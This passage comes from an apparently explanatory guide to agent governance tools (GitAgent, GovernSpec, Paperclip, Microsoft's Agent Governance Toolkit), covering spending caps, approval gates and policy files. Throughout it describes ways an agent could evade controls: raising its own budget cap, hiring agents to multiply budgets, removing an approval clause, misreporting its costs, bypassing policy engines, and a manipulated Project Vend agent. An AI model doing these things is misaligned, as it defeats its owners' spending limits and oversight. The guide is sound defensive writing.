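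The conflict list only forbids pairs of roles, so it misses some unsafe settings. For example, someone could add `approve` to the maker's permissions without changing the assignments. The `[maker, checker]` entry doesn't prevent this, so a person needs to read the permissions too.

The validator also checks files before launch, not loans afterwards, and someone has to run it. Lyzr's *CLI Reference* lists the regulatory check as an option on the `validate` command. It is best run with the automatic tests on every proposed change, where a failure can block the merge. GitAgent checks compliance settings again when an agent starts, but Lyzr says a missing setting produces a printed warning.

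A valid file doesn't stop an agent from approving a loan if its login to the lending system allows it. The two agents need separate accounts, and the lending system should refuse an approval from the account that made the proposal. Running them on different models may also help, since two copies of one model could well accept the same forged payslip.

In a paper on the standard, Kapale (2026), who works on the project, offers a proof that an agent cannot bypass a conflict declared in `DUTIES.md` if two conditions hold. The site hosting the repository must refuse unapproved changes to the main version ("branch protection"), and the agent must have no right to overwrite the recorded history ("force-push"). Any charter repository should have these settings, because they stop an agent from deleting the rule that constrains it. But they protect only the repository, and an agent with a login it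 should not have could approve its own loan without touching those files.

### Adapting someone else's agent

The simplest way to customise an agent is to fork it, or make a separate copy that stays linked to the original. GitAgent's worked example is a team of three research agents from NVIDIA: an orchestrator, a planner and a researcher. A law firm could fork it and rewrite `SOUL.md` for legal research without changing the Python code, then offer improvements back through a pull request. However, later fixes to the original rules reach the fork only if somebody adds them.

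The alternative is to inherit from a parent agent by putting its address in the `extends` field of `agent.yaml`. A company could keep its general purchasing rules in the parent and let each department add its own. Lyzr documents how the files combine:

- The child's `SOUL.md` replaces the parent's. If the child has none, the parent's applies.
- The parent's `RULES.md` comes first, and the child's is added below it.
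- The child gets the parent's skills and tools, but its own version wins where two have the same name.

Adding one rule file to another doesn't resolve contradictions. If the parent bans gift cards and the child allows them under $20, the model receives both rules and has to choose between them. The treatment of tools is riskier, because a department could replace the parent's `place_order`, which has a $25 check, with a tool of the same name that has no check. The compliance settings and `DUTIES.md` aren't on the list of merged files, so a child agent's files should restate any role conflict it depends on.

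Lyzr warns that this merging works only in the `claude` adapter (an adapter is the converter for one target program). Exports to the OpenAI and CrewAI formats ignore `extends`, so the company's ban on gift cards would be missing from the exported agent. Anyone who relies on inherited rules should check that they are in the exported file before using it.

Builders can also bring in other agents as dependencies, each with a version. The way they write the version matters:

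| Entry | What the builder gets |
|---|---|
| `1.0.0` | That release |
| `^1.0.0` | By the usual convention, any release from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 |
| `main` | Whatever is newest on the main branch |

Only the exact number pins the version. GitAgent and Lyzr both show `extends` as a web address with no version, so a change to the parent could reach the child at the next fresh install. Kapale lists pinned chains of parent agents as future work. Until then, copying the parent's most important rules into the child's own repository is safer, although someone has to keep the copy up to date.

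### Which rules survive an export

Kapale counts 15 export targets, many of which produce instructions for a model to read. The `system-prompt` format joins the definition into one Markdown document, and the exports for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot also produce instruction files. In these files, the rules from `RULES.md`, the separation of maker and checker, and any requirement for human approval are just text, so a program that reads only the instruction file has no mechanism to enforce them.

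Exports that generate code keep more of the structure, but not necessarily the checks. The OpenAI export creates Python "stubs" for the tools, functions with a name and inputs that a programmer still has to complete. A proposed exporter for LangChain, another agent framework, does the same, and its developer rated its tool support as partial for this reason (AJAmit17, 2026, *feat(adapters): add LangChain export adapter & runner with multi-provider support*). After either export, someone would have to reconnect the spending check inside Dana's `place_order`.

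One conversion looks seriously misleading. According to Lyzr's *Framework Adapters*, the adapter for the OpenClaw agent program turns the "human in the loop" setting into `thinking=high`. That presumably makes the model reason longer before it acts, which is no substitute for a person's approval.

Hooks are the main exception to this. A hook is a small program that runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. It receives the tool's name and the request details, and can block the call. The `claude` adapter carries hooks over to Claude Code, so a rule in a working hook stays enforced there. If the agent moves to a text-only format, the same rule becomes an instructed one.

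### What a pull request shows

When a company keeps an agent's files in Git, a change to its rules can go through a pull request, and everyone with access to the repository can read it. The reviewer sees the exact lines that changed. If someone raised the studio's purchase limit, the comparison might look like this:

```diff
- max_per_transaction_cents: 2500
+ max_per_transaction_cents: 25000
```

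The amounts are in cents, so the limit has gone from $25 to $250, possibly because somebody typed an extra zero. A reviewer is more likely to notice a change like this in a two-line comparison than in a revised ten-page policy. The history keeps every version, so the company can return to an earlier one if the new one causes trouble. GitAgent recommends the same process for the agent's own changes. When the agent learns a new skill or adds to its memory, it opens a pull request and a person decides whether to accept it.

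Dana should be a required reviewer for all four files, because repository access alone doesn't ensure that she checks changes to them. The agent also needs its own account. If it uses hers, the history will attribute its edits to her, and it might be able to approve them itself.

The Git history records edits but leaves out most of what the agent did. GitAgent can keep a log of actions, which Lyzr places in a folder called `.gitagent`. But Git ignores that folder in GitAgent's standard layout, so the log isn't part of the protected history. A company that needs the log as evidence should send copies somewhere the agent can't edit.

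A text comparison also can't show how behaviour will change. Replacing the model takes one line in `agent.yaml` and leaves every rule intact, yet it can change how the agent spends, as Chen and colleagues found with repeat charges. Adding sensible rules can also have unexpected effects. In *Contractual Skills*, Liu (2026) gave eight models simulated business tools, some high-risk, along with different amounts of written guidance. Qwen3.6-Plus tried to use high-risk tools 12 times with no guidance and never with the most structured version. Claude Opus 4.7's attempts rose from 2 with no guidance to 4 with the structured version and 6 with a plainer text containing similar information.

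Liu ran only 24 trials per model across all the versions, so the rise for Opus could be chance. Still, a reviewer comparing the texts would have had no reason to expect it. Before accepting a change, a team should therefore run the agent on a fixed set of cases, such as the four trial orders around Dana's $25 limit, and attach the results to the pull request. The team should rerun the same cases when the model changes.

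### How spending limits entered the standard

GitAgent's first public version had no field for how much an agent could spend. In a request for comments (*RFC*) on the project's GitHub page, Danbi58 proposed a `financial_governance` block with limits per transaction and per month, allowed categories, and an amount above which a person must approve the spending. The project adopted a revised block in version 0.4, released in May 2026.

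Danbi58 supported the proposal with four incidents and argued that a declared limit, enforced while the agent runs, would have prevented all of them. The strongest example is an agent that was supposed to hand out small token rewards but sent about $441,000 worth to a stranger after a crash and a decimal error. A limit on each transfer would have stopped that. The other cases are less convincing. In one, thieves ran up $82,314 on a startup's stolen Google key, and they had no reason to go through the startup's agent or its limits. In another, four agents sent each other requests for 11 days at a cost of $47,000. A $50 limit per transaction might never have been triggered, because each model call usually costs very little, but a monthly limit that counted model usage would have been.

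Danbi58's version of the block named a payment-control service, Valkurai, and included its web address and a setting for its access key. The revised version, which Kapale describes, keeps only a name for the service, and the validator rejects anything that looks like a web address, so that the standard stays neutral between vendors. The revised version also leaves out a shared message format for payments until at least two working systems exist to base one on.

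Most of Dana's limits fit the new block:

```yaml
compliance:
  financial_governance:
    enabled: true
    firewall: studio-card
    spending:
      max_per_transaction_cents: 15000
      max_monthly_cents: 60000
      currency: USD
    approval:
      require_above_cents: 2500
      timeout_minutes: 2880
      auto_deny_on_timeout: true
```

Some details of her charter get lost. The published example has one monthly total, so it has no obvious place for her separate $300 limit on unapproved orders. It restricts categories of goods, not individual vendors. Her charter allows two working days, but 2,880 minutes is two calendar days, so a request sent on Friday afternoon would expire on Sunday.

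The block only states the limits, so separate code has to enforce them. Kapale describes a hook, `check-spending.sh`, that reads the limit, compares it with the pending payment and stops the call if the payment is too large. A reference version of that hook is still on the project's list of future work, so a builder has to write one. Checking a single payment is fairly easy, but enforcing the monthly limit is harder because the hook needs a reliable running total that the agent can't alter. Paperclip, a template for whole companies of agents, comes with working budget caps.

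Kapale's design does set `fail_open: false`, an important safeguard that blocks the payment if the hook crashes or times out. Stripe, by contrast, falls back on the card's standard rules when a business's own check times out. Keeping the hook in the agent's repository also lets one pull request show both the new limit and the code that applies it. Branch protection covers only the copy of the hook on the hosting site, so the agent must not be able to edit the copy that is running.

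AJAmit17 reported that the pull request adding the block to the validator left out a type declaration, which made the whole project fail to build until a later fix. The released version includes that fix, but a company should still test the exact version it installs with one payment above the limit.

### GovernSpec: one contract, many instruction files

Large software teams often use several coding agents, each with its own instruction file, and the rules in those files become inconsistent over time. GovernSpec, another MIT-licensed project, keeps the rules in one contract file, `govern.yaml`, and compiles it into `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, Cursor rules and several other formats. To change a rule, the team edits the contract and recompiles it.

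A GovernSpec contract is closer to a charter than GitAgent's minimal manifest is. The sample, for a code-review agent, lists an owner, a goal, permissions, constraints, when to ask a person, the required output, and tests. It forbids changes to files and has a setting that turns off purchases. It has no field for a spending amount, so Dana's $25 limit would have to be a sentence under `constraints`.

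GovernSpec handles inherited rules better than GitAgent. Teams can keep shared rules in a separate file and import them, and if permissions conflict, the stricter one applies. For example, if the shared file turns purchases off, a department can't turn them back on in its own contract. Sentences in the constraint lists can still contradict each other, because the tool only combines the lists and removes duplicates.

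The compiled permissions are mostly instructed rules. GovernSpec states that it is not a permission sandbox or a runtime enforcement system and can't guarantee that a model will obey. Its tests run on the agent's finished output, so they can confirm that a report has a "Findings" section and stays under 800 words, but not that the agent left the files alone while writing it.

Liu, who created GovernSpec, has tested whether contracts in its style improve agents' work, but did not test its compiler. The experiments used "skills", which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A "contractual skill" arranges those instructions under headings such as permissions, human approval, evidence and handoff. Eight models carried out 15 invented business tasks with different versions of the instructions, and other models scored each of the 960 results out of 5.

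The contractual skills scored 0.12 to 0.44 points higher than no skill on all eight models. Liu also tested a plain version with similar information but no contract headings. Compared with that version, the contractual skills scored slightly higher on six models and slightly lower on two, with a largest gap of 0.08 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the agent the rules, while the headings seem mainly to help people and programs find them.

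In another experiment, Liu rewrote eight public skills as contracts, and the share of results with a critical error fell from 8.3% to 1.3%. This time there was no plain rewrite for comparison, so the improvement may come from rules that the originals lacked rather than from the contract format. The tasks were also invented, and models scored the results. For an owner like Dana with limited time, the results suggest that looking for missing rules is more useful than reformatting the ones she has.

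## A company template with roles and budgets: Paperclip

Paperclip is open-source software that arranges AI agents into a company with job titles, managers, monthly budgets and a human board. It includes code to enforce spending limits, whereas GitAgent lets builders specify a limit but leaves them to write the enforcement code. Users can export the company as a template for others to import and adapt.

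Users bring their own agents to Paperclip, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, and give the company a goal. A chief executive agent turns the goal into a plan and assigns tasks to the agents below it. Agents mostly work in short sessions called heartbeats. Paperclip wakes an agent on a schedule, or when someone assigns it a task, and the agent checks its task list, does some work and stops. The board consists of human users, often just one, who set budgets, decide on requests and can pause any agent. According to Paperclip's *Approvals*, the chief executive can't start tasks until the board approves its strategy.

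Paperclip has the same MIT licence as GitAgent and runs on the user's own computer or server. By August 2026 it had about 79,200 GitHub stars, which are only bookmarks and don't show that anyone runs the software. Its makers say someone with a single agent probably doesn't need it, so Dana's studio can keep its simple ordering program.

### What a company template contains

A template is a folder of Markdown files and one settings file. The layout follows Agent Companies, a draft specification that Paperclip uses but that is meant to work with any similar program.

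| File | What it describes |
|---|---|
| `COMPANY.md` | The company's name, description and goals |
| `TEAM.md` | A group of agents and the agent that manages them |
| `AGENTS.md` | One agent's title, manager, skills and instructions |
| `PROJECT.md` | A group of related tasks |
| `TASK.md` | One task, the agent that does it, and whether it recurs |
| `SKILL.md` | Instructions for a particular kind of work |
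| `.paperclip.yaml` | Budgets, permissions, approval policies, schedules and the program that runs each agent |

The role definition is in `AGENTS.md`, and the published samples are thin. In Galyarder Labs' *Example company*, a software engineer reports to the chief technology officer and has instructions to build features, fix bugs, write tests and join code reviews. This covers the job but not its limits. An engineer agent with these instructions could sign up for a paid testing service and reasonably think it was doing its work. An invented role file for a market researcher shows how little it takes to fix this:

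```markdown
---
name: Researcher
title: Market Researcher
reportsTo: cmo
skills:
  - web-research
---

You find and compare suppliers for the company's products.
You do not contact suppliers, open accounts or buy reports.
If a task needs a paid source, ask the board and wait.
```

The three sentences at the end are instructed rules. Some of the labels, however, affect what an agent is permitted to do. According to Paperclip's programmer reference, *Agents*, an agent's title is only for display and is separate from its role. An agent with the role `ceo` can hire other agents by default and can change their permissions. Anyone reading a template should therefore check which agents have that role, whatever their titles are.

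The specification has no field for a review date or for the person responsible for an agent. The `owner` field in `PROJECT.md` names an agent, not a person. As with GitAgent, a company has to add the review date and the responsible person as plain text, and `COMPANY.md` is a sensible place for them.

Budgets and permissions are in `.paperclip.yaml` because the specification keeps settings for one product out of the shared files. Other programs should ignore a settings file they don't understand, so a template moved to another program would keep its agents' titles and instructions but could lose every spending limit, much as GitAgent's exports can lose their checks. This risk is mostly theoretical so far, because the Agent Companies repository had only 78 stars in April 2026 and the installer release described in Pkg Stats' *companies.sh* (2026) supports only Paperclip.

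The specification is stricter than GitAgent about borrowed files. A template can point to a skill in someone else's repository, but in strict mode the reference must give the exact commit (one saved version of the files). The reference can also include a digital fingerprint of the file, and an importing program should refuse a file that doesn't match it. A later change to the borrowed skill therefore can't enter the company unnoticed, whereas a change to a GitAgent parent could. The importing program should also warn the user about missing licences and any scripts the template contains.

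An export never includes passwords, keys, file paths on the original machine or internal database numbers, according to Paperclip's *Export & Import*. It does include the names of the keys an agent needs, and the new user supplies the values.

By default, a command-line export includes only the company and its agents. The web page also selects every current project and every task, according to Paperclip's *Company Administration*. Tasks may mention clients, prices or unfinished plans, so the author should deselect the tasks and read the remaining files before publishing a template.

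### Importing someone else's company

Users should update Paperclip to version 2026.416.0 or later before importing anything. Oasis Security's *Paperclip agent vulnerabilities technical report* describes a critical flaw in how earlier versions import companies, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* lists another serious flaw in how agents could change their own configuration in those versions.

Paperclip always prepares a preview before it imports a template. On the web page, each file has a label showing whether Paperclip will create, update, skip or replace something. On the command line, adding `--dry-run` stops the process after the preview. Paperclip's *Company Commands* also describes a `--ref` option that selects one version of a template on GitHub. Setting it to an exact commit is worthwhile because the template's author could change the files between the preview and the import.

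If the user imports into an existing company, some names may already be taken. Suppose both the company and the template have an agent called `ceo`:

| Choice | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rename (default) | The new agent arrives under another name, such as `ceo-2` | The company may now have two agents that can hire |
| Skip | The existing `ceo` stays and the new one is left behind | Other imported agents may depend on instructions that the old `ceo` lacks |
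| Replace | The new `ceo` overwrites the old one | Without a backup, the old settings are lost |

Replacing is risky, so Paperclip's server blocks it for ordinary imports into an existing company and leaves it to an administrator. Importing a stranger's template as a new company avoids this risk. Paperclip keeps each company's data separate, so the user can try the template there and later move only the useful agents into the existing company.

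Paperclip imports agents with scheduled heartbeats switched off so that the user can check the settings and choose budgets before the agents start spending money. Assigning a task to an agent or mentioning it in a comment can still wake it. The safest approach is to pause each imported agent by hand, because Paperclip does not wake a paused agent for any reason.

Before switching the schedule on, the user should check:

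- **The program and model behind each agent.** If the template doesn't name a program, Paperclip may choose one. The same role can also cost far more on a stronger model.
- **The budgets.** The template may contain its author's figures, or none. Paperclip treats a missing company budget as unlimited.
- **The hiring switch.** If board approval for new agents is off, the chief executive can hire without asking.
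- **The keys.** A template may ask for access to email or a payment account. An agent that only writes reports needs neither.
- **The instructions and recurring tasks.** A weekly task that made sense for the template's author may now send messages to the wrong people.

The setting that requires approval for new hires is easy to miss. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *paperclipai/paperclip v2026.428.0* (2026), anyone who wants new companies to keep requiring approval must turn it on when creating or importing them.

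### How the budget cap works

Paperclip enforces budget caps by adding up costs and stopping work when a cap is reached. A cap can apply to the whole company, one agent or one project. Company and agent caps normally cover a calendar month, while a project cap normally covers the project's whole life.

Paperclip's product page *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* gives the example of a Researcher agent with a $50 monthly cap. A run is one working session.

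| Recorded spending | What happens |
|---|---|
| $40 | Paperclip records a warning, and the Researcher keeps working |
| $47 | The Researcher is still under its cap, and one more run is under way |
| $53 | That run finishes, having cost $6. Paperclip pauses the Researcher and cancels its other runs |

The overshoot occurs because Paperclip records a run's cost only after the run ends. The recorded total was still $47 during the last run, and by the time it reached $53, the model had done the work and the bill was due. The $53 in the company's own example disproves the promise in Paperclip's user guide, *Costs*, that an agent won't spend "a cent beyond" its limit.

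If an agent does one run at a time, it can exceed its cap by no more than the cost of its last run. Several runs at once can exceed it by more. With a $50 cap, if three $6 runs were under way when the total was $47, the final total could approach $65. Paperclip would cancel two of the runs when the first one finished, but the company would still pay for what they had already used. An owner who can't spend more than $50 could set the cap at $44, which keeps the total below $50 if the agent does one run at a time and no run costs more than $6.

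The warning at $40 also gives little notice, since two more $6 runs would take the Researcher to $52. Owners can set the warning lower, at 70% for example. But according to Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it*, Paperclip doesn't send warnings to outside services by itself. Somebody has to check the Costs page or set up a routine that posts the warnings to a chat channel.

Monthly caps reset at midnight UTC on the first, and agents that Paperclip paused only for budget reasons then restart automatically. An agent that got stuck in an expensive loop on the 30th could therefore resume the same loop with another $50. Whoever finds a paused agent should also pause it manually until they know what went wrong.

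The cap is much less effective for agents that use a subscription. With an API key, the provider charges for each token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word, so every run has a price. A Claude or ChatGPT subscription has a flat fee, which goes in a separate finance ledger, and Paperclip records each run as $0. An agent on a subscription can therefore work all month without getting any closer to a $50 cap, although the subscription's own usage limits may stop it.

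Other runs have an unknown cost because a developer tool may report how many tokens an agent used but not their price. Paperclip's *Costs*, an API reference with the same title as the user guide, explains that the software marks this usage as "unpriced" rather than free. This makes the accounts more accurate, but the usage still doesn't count toward the spending cap because it has no dollar amount.

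The reference also allows an agent to report its own costs, although the software that connects the agent to Paperclip normally does this. It is better to leave reporting to that software, because an agent could get its costs wrong and the cap would then apply to the wrong total.

Paperclip recommends testing a spending cap on a trial agent. The user sets a limit of 50 cents, submits an invented cost of 60 cents and confirms that the agent pauses. This tests the pause well, but it doesn't show that real runs report their costs. An agent on a subscription would pass the test and then record $0 for all its work. The user should also give the agent a small real task and check that its cost appears.

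For tighter control, Paperclip suggests putting a gateway program, such as LiteLLM or Portkey, between the agents and the model provider. A run usually involves many requests to a model, and a gateway can refuse the next request instead of waiting for the run to end. It can still allow small overruns, and an agent that contacts the provider directly bypasses the gateway.

### Who can raise a cap

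According to Paperclip's API documentation from March 2026, agents can update their own budgets, but only board members can change the company's. If so, an agent close to its $50 cap could have raised the cap to $500. Paperclip's *Costs and budgets*, a guide from the same month, describes the warning and the pause but doesn't mention this ability.

According to Paperclip's product page, only a human board user can now raise a cap. The page includes a product comparison that Paperclip checked on 23 November 2026. But the programmers' reference doesn't specify who may change an agent's budget, and an old installation might still follow the March rule. A company that depends on the cap can check in a few minutes by trying to raise a trial agent's budget with that agent's own key, which Paperclip should refuse.

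Agents may also be able to get around a cap by hiring. According to Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires*, a request for a new agent includes a monthly budget, and the agent becomes active immediately if the company doesn't require approval. If an engineer agent had used up its $50, the chief executive could hire a second engineer with another $50. The company would then be spending twice as much on the same work without having changed anyone's cap. Requiring approval for hires prevents this, and a company-wide cap limits the damage if someone turns approval off. In some other systems, agents have to share one budget.

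### The approval gate for real purchases

The budget cap covers the cost of running the agents, but not necessarily what they buy. Paperclip checks the cap when it receives a report of model usage, and it records other charges in the finance ledger. If the Researcher bought a $400 market report with the company card, the agent's recorded spending could stay at $47.

For purchases, Paperclip recommends an approval gate. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* includes a clause to paste into an agent's instructions. The agent must stop and ask the board before it:

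- spends $25 or more on a one-time purchase
- starts "any new recurring subscription, regardless of cost"
- switches to a model that costs more than twice as much per token
- pays anyone who isn't on the approved-vendors list.

This clause is well written because its figures are testable, it covers subscriptions that start with a cheap first month, and it requires the agent to give up the purchase if the board refuses. Dana would need to change the first line slightly, because her assistant may place an order of exactly $25 on its own. She would also add her rule on split orders.

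When a purchase meets one of these conditions, the agent sends the board a request that describes the purchase and its risks. Paperclip's example request is for a $20-a-month hosting plan and includes the reason for buying it, the vendor and a cheaper alternative. The agent marks the task as blocked and stops. If a board member approves or rejects the request, Paperclip wakes the agent and passes on the decision. If the board member asks for changes, the agent doesn't wake until its next heartbeat or until someone comments on the task.

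The clause is an instructed rule, however firmly it is worded. Paperclip can't detect that an agent is about to spend money. The guide warns that a model that ignores its instructions can bypass the gate, and so can an agent imported from another company, whose instructions may lack the clause. An agent may also be able to remove the clause, because Paperclip lets an agent or a manager above it change which file the agent's instructions come from.

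The guide recommends keeping a budget cap as well and says it will catch purchases that bypass the gate. The cap will catch a switch to an expensive model, because that raises the recorded cost of the agent's runs. It generally won't catch a chair or a software subscription bought on the company card, for the same reason that it would miss the $400 report.

Paperclip's marketing makes the gate sound stronger than it is. Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed* lists spending above a threshold among the actions that will wait for a person, but the guide shows that the agent has to stop itself and the software doesn't block the payment. Two newer features make approvals easier to handle. The April release added review stages to tasks, and the software moves each task through them automatically (Paperclip's *v2026.416.0*, 2026). In August, Paperclip (2026) introduced Decisions, in which an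 agent proposes a specific action and a person approves or declines it. Both features help only with work that already goes through Paperclip, so an agent with a browser and a card number can still buy something without proposing it.

Paperclip says it doesn't enforce the gate in software because enforcement would be very hard to build for all the different agents people connect to it. To catch every purchase, a program would have to watch every web request the agent made, every command it ran, and any file containing passwords or keys.

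A company can enforce the rule more simply by controlling the means of payment. It gives the card details to one small program and not to any agent. To buy something, an agent has to send that program the vendor, the amount and the number of the approval. The program then asks Paperclip for the approval record and pays only if:

- a board member has approved the request
- the vendor matches and the total is no higher than the approved amount
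- nobody has already used the approval for another purchase.

Dana's `place_order` program works in roughly this way. An agent that forgot the clause could still request a $400 chair, but the payment would fail. The program should also refuse requests that lack a price or a vendor, because Paperclip doesn't require agents to include either in an approval request. The agents must have no other way to pay, such as a card saved in a browser, store credit or an account that bills later.

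### Do job titles and a manager improve results?

The user guide suggests monthly budgets of $30–50 for a chief executive, $20–40 for a manager and $10–25 for a worker. A company with one chief executive, one manager and two workers would have a monthly budget of $70–140, with around two-thirds going to the chief executive and manager. To be worth that money, they should make the workers noticeably better.

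Project Vend is a useful test because it added a manager agent to a business that was already running. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which later opened the shop that Luna ran, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic published accounts of two phases of the project.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month and had no manager. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and send emails. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

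The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The biggest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also ignored a customer who offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. It announced that it would stop, but was offering discounts again within days.

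For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Claudius also got a manager, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided on requests for special treatment. The shop did much better and rarely had a week in which it lost money.

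Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices and waiting times went up, but they were realistic. The procedure was only an instruction, so Claudius could have skipped it. It probably worked because it specified exactly what to do and when, whereas "make a profit" leaves the agent to work that out while talking to a customer who wants a bargain.

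The manager's record was much less impressive. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got much of the generosity in another form. Seymour refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. An approver that agrees to eight in nine requests is a weak control, especially when asking takes time and money. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

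The two agents, Claudius and Seymour, could also make the same mistake. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, both agents liked the idea, and another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. On some nights, the agents chatted until morning and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In Paperclip, such a conversation would count towards both agents' budgets if they were billed by the token.

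These results don't show that a manager agent can never help, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, procedures and management in the same phase and had no second shop without a manager for comparison. Today's models are also much stronger than Sonnet 4.5. Still, a manager that has similar training to the agent it supervises, and sees mostly what that agent tells it, seems likely to miss many of the same mistakes. A manager with separate information, such as the price paid for each item, would have a better chance of catching errors, as would a simple program that rejected any sale below cost.

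Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise while Claudius handled the rest of the shop. Clothius had its own job instead of checking another agent's work. Having separate work to do is a better reason to add a role to a Paperclip template than the fact that human companies have that role. A user starting with two worker agents could manage them directly for a few weeks and add a manager only if coordinating them took too much time.

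During a staff vote on what to call the new chief executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Paperclip offers some protection against this because it stores each agent's role on the server and checks it before allowing a hire or a change of permissions. Someone who claimed in a comment to be the new chief executive would gain no power over hiring or permissions. However, the agent reading the comment might still believe the claim and buy whatever that person requested.

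## Approved-tool lists as policy files: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Paperclip relies on the agent to follow its purchase rule because it can't monitor each tool call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that checks tool calls before they run. Its rules are in text files, so a charter's list of approved tools can also be the file that a program enforces.

Microsoft released the toolkit in April 2026 under the MIT licence. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages that builders can install separately. The most important one for a charter is Agent OS, a policy engine that checks each proposed action against a set of rules. Other packages handle agents' identities, the messages between them and emergency shutdown. The toolkit plugs into LangChain, CrewAI and other common agent frameworks, and Microsoft hopes to hand it to a foundation.

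According to Microsoft's release notes, the toolkit added human approvals and inherited policies in late April, then budgets for a task, an agent or a whole organisation in May. Version 4.0, released in June, merged 45 Python packages into five and fixed several ways to bypass the authorisation checks, which is a strong reason to upgrade from older versions. Microsoft also introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June and is making it the policy layer of version 5.0.

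*Agent Governance Toolkit*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies to wait for stable packages and the move to a foundation before relying on Microsoft's toolkit in production. Anyone who uses it sooner should pin an exact version. Rubinlake expects most teams to have more trouble deciding who owns the policy files than running the engine.

### One tool call from request to result

Suppose Dana's studio adds a billing assistant that reminds clients about unpaid invoices. The model requests `send_email` with an address and some text. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* and Microsoft's *agt-policies* describe what happens next:

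1. The application holds the request and collects the facts that the rules need. These include the tool's name, the address and the text, plus anything the application has recorded about the session.
2. The policy engine applies the rules and returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, transform, deny or escalate.
3. The application acts on the verdict. "Allow" and "warn" let the email go, and "transform" lets it go with changes, such as an account number removed. "Deny" blocks it. "Escalate" refers it to an approver, and blocks it if the application has no approver set up.
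4. If the tool runs, another check can inspect its result before the model reads it. This is a chance to catch prompt injection.

If the policy engine fails, the verdict is "deny". This is safer for a payment or an email, but a broken engine can stop all the agent's work.

The engine only returns a verdict, so its limits don't apply to a tool that the application runs without consulting it. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, objects that the toolkit's core engine runs in the same process as the agent, so a compromised agent could change the rules or call tools directly. Keeping the email password in a separate program, as Dana does with the studio's card, would reduce that risk.

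Builders also need to check what information the rules receive. In the setup described in Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, the YAML rules run before the agent starts and receive only the incoming message and a few details such as the time. Separate lists of allowed and denied tools then control each tool call. In that setup, a YAML rule about `send_email` would have no tool name to match.

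### Reading a policy file line by line

Six weeks before the launch, the toolkit's creator published a much shorter example of the same idea. Siddique (2026), in *agent-governance*, added it to awesome-copilot, GitHub's public collection of material for coding assistants, where it is in the folder `skills/agent-governance`. GitHub's *agent-governance* has both the policy format and the Python code that applies it, so a reader can check what each line really does. A policy for the billing assistant in this format might look like this:

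```yaml
name: billing-assistant
allowed_tools:
  - read_invoice
  - read_client_file
  - send_email
blocked_tools:
  - delete_record
blocked_patterns:
  - "(?i)password\\s*[:=]"
  - "(?i)drop\\s+\\w+"
max_calls_per_request: 40
require_human_approval:
  - send_email
```

`allowed_tools` is the approved-tools list. The code refuses any tool that isn't on it, unless the list is empty, in which case the code allows every tool that the file doesn't block. This is dangerous because someone could empty the list to disable the assistant and instead give it access to all those tools. The full toolkit treats an empty list the same way, and version 5.0 keeps that meaning for old policy files. The example would be better if it followed GitHub's *Agent Safety & Governance*, which advises builders to always define an explicit list and to refuse an action when a check is ambiguous.

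`blocked_tools` overrides the approved list. `delete_record` isn't approved here, but blocking it also prevents its use if somebody later adds it to the approved list by mistake or empties that list.

`blocked_patterns` stops calls that contain certain text. The first pattern matches the word "password" followed by a colon or an equals sign, so it catches "password: tulip" but misses "the password is tulip". The second is a simplified version of GitHub's pattern for commands that delete database tables. It matches "drop" followed by any other word, so it would also block a message inviting a client to "drop by the studio". The code checks only plain-text inputs, so it would miss a password inside a list.

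`max_calls_per_request` limits total calls rather than calls per request, because the code never resets the count. Agents whose policies have the same name also share the count if they run in the same program. After 40 calls in total, the assistant would stop working until someone restarted the program.

`require_human_approval` blocks the call with an error message stating that a person must approve it, but the code doesn't send anyone a request. The builder has to add the request, a place to record the answer and a way to resume the call. The assistant must not be able to record the answer itself, for the same reason that GitAgent keeps makers and checkers apart.

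The toolkit checks only tools that a programmer has wrapped in its `govern` function, so a tool left unwrapped is unrestricted even if it is on the blocked list. The log records completed calls and errors inside tools, but not calls refused under the policy, which a reviewer would most want to see. The file format has no field for an owner or a review date. Adding `owner: Dana Reyes` would make the file fail to load, because the code rejects unknown fields, so Dana would have to put her name in a comment.

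These flaws would be minor in a textbook example, but they matter more in a skill because coding assistants load it and may copy its code into real projects. A skills registry shows about 8,800 installs of this skill a week. A builder who uses it should at least fix the empty list and the call counter.

### Combining a company policy with a team policy

A larger company would probably have one policy for everybody and another for each team. GitHub's example combines them so that the stricter setting wins:

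| Setting | Company | Billing team | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | `read_invoice`, `send_email`, `search_web` | `read_invoice`, `send_email`, `export_data` | `read_invoice`, `send_email` |
| Blocked tools | `run_shell` | `delete_record` | Both |
| Call limit | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Needs approval | `send_email` | None | `send_email` |

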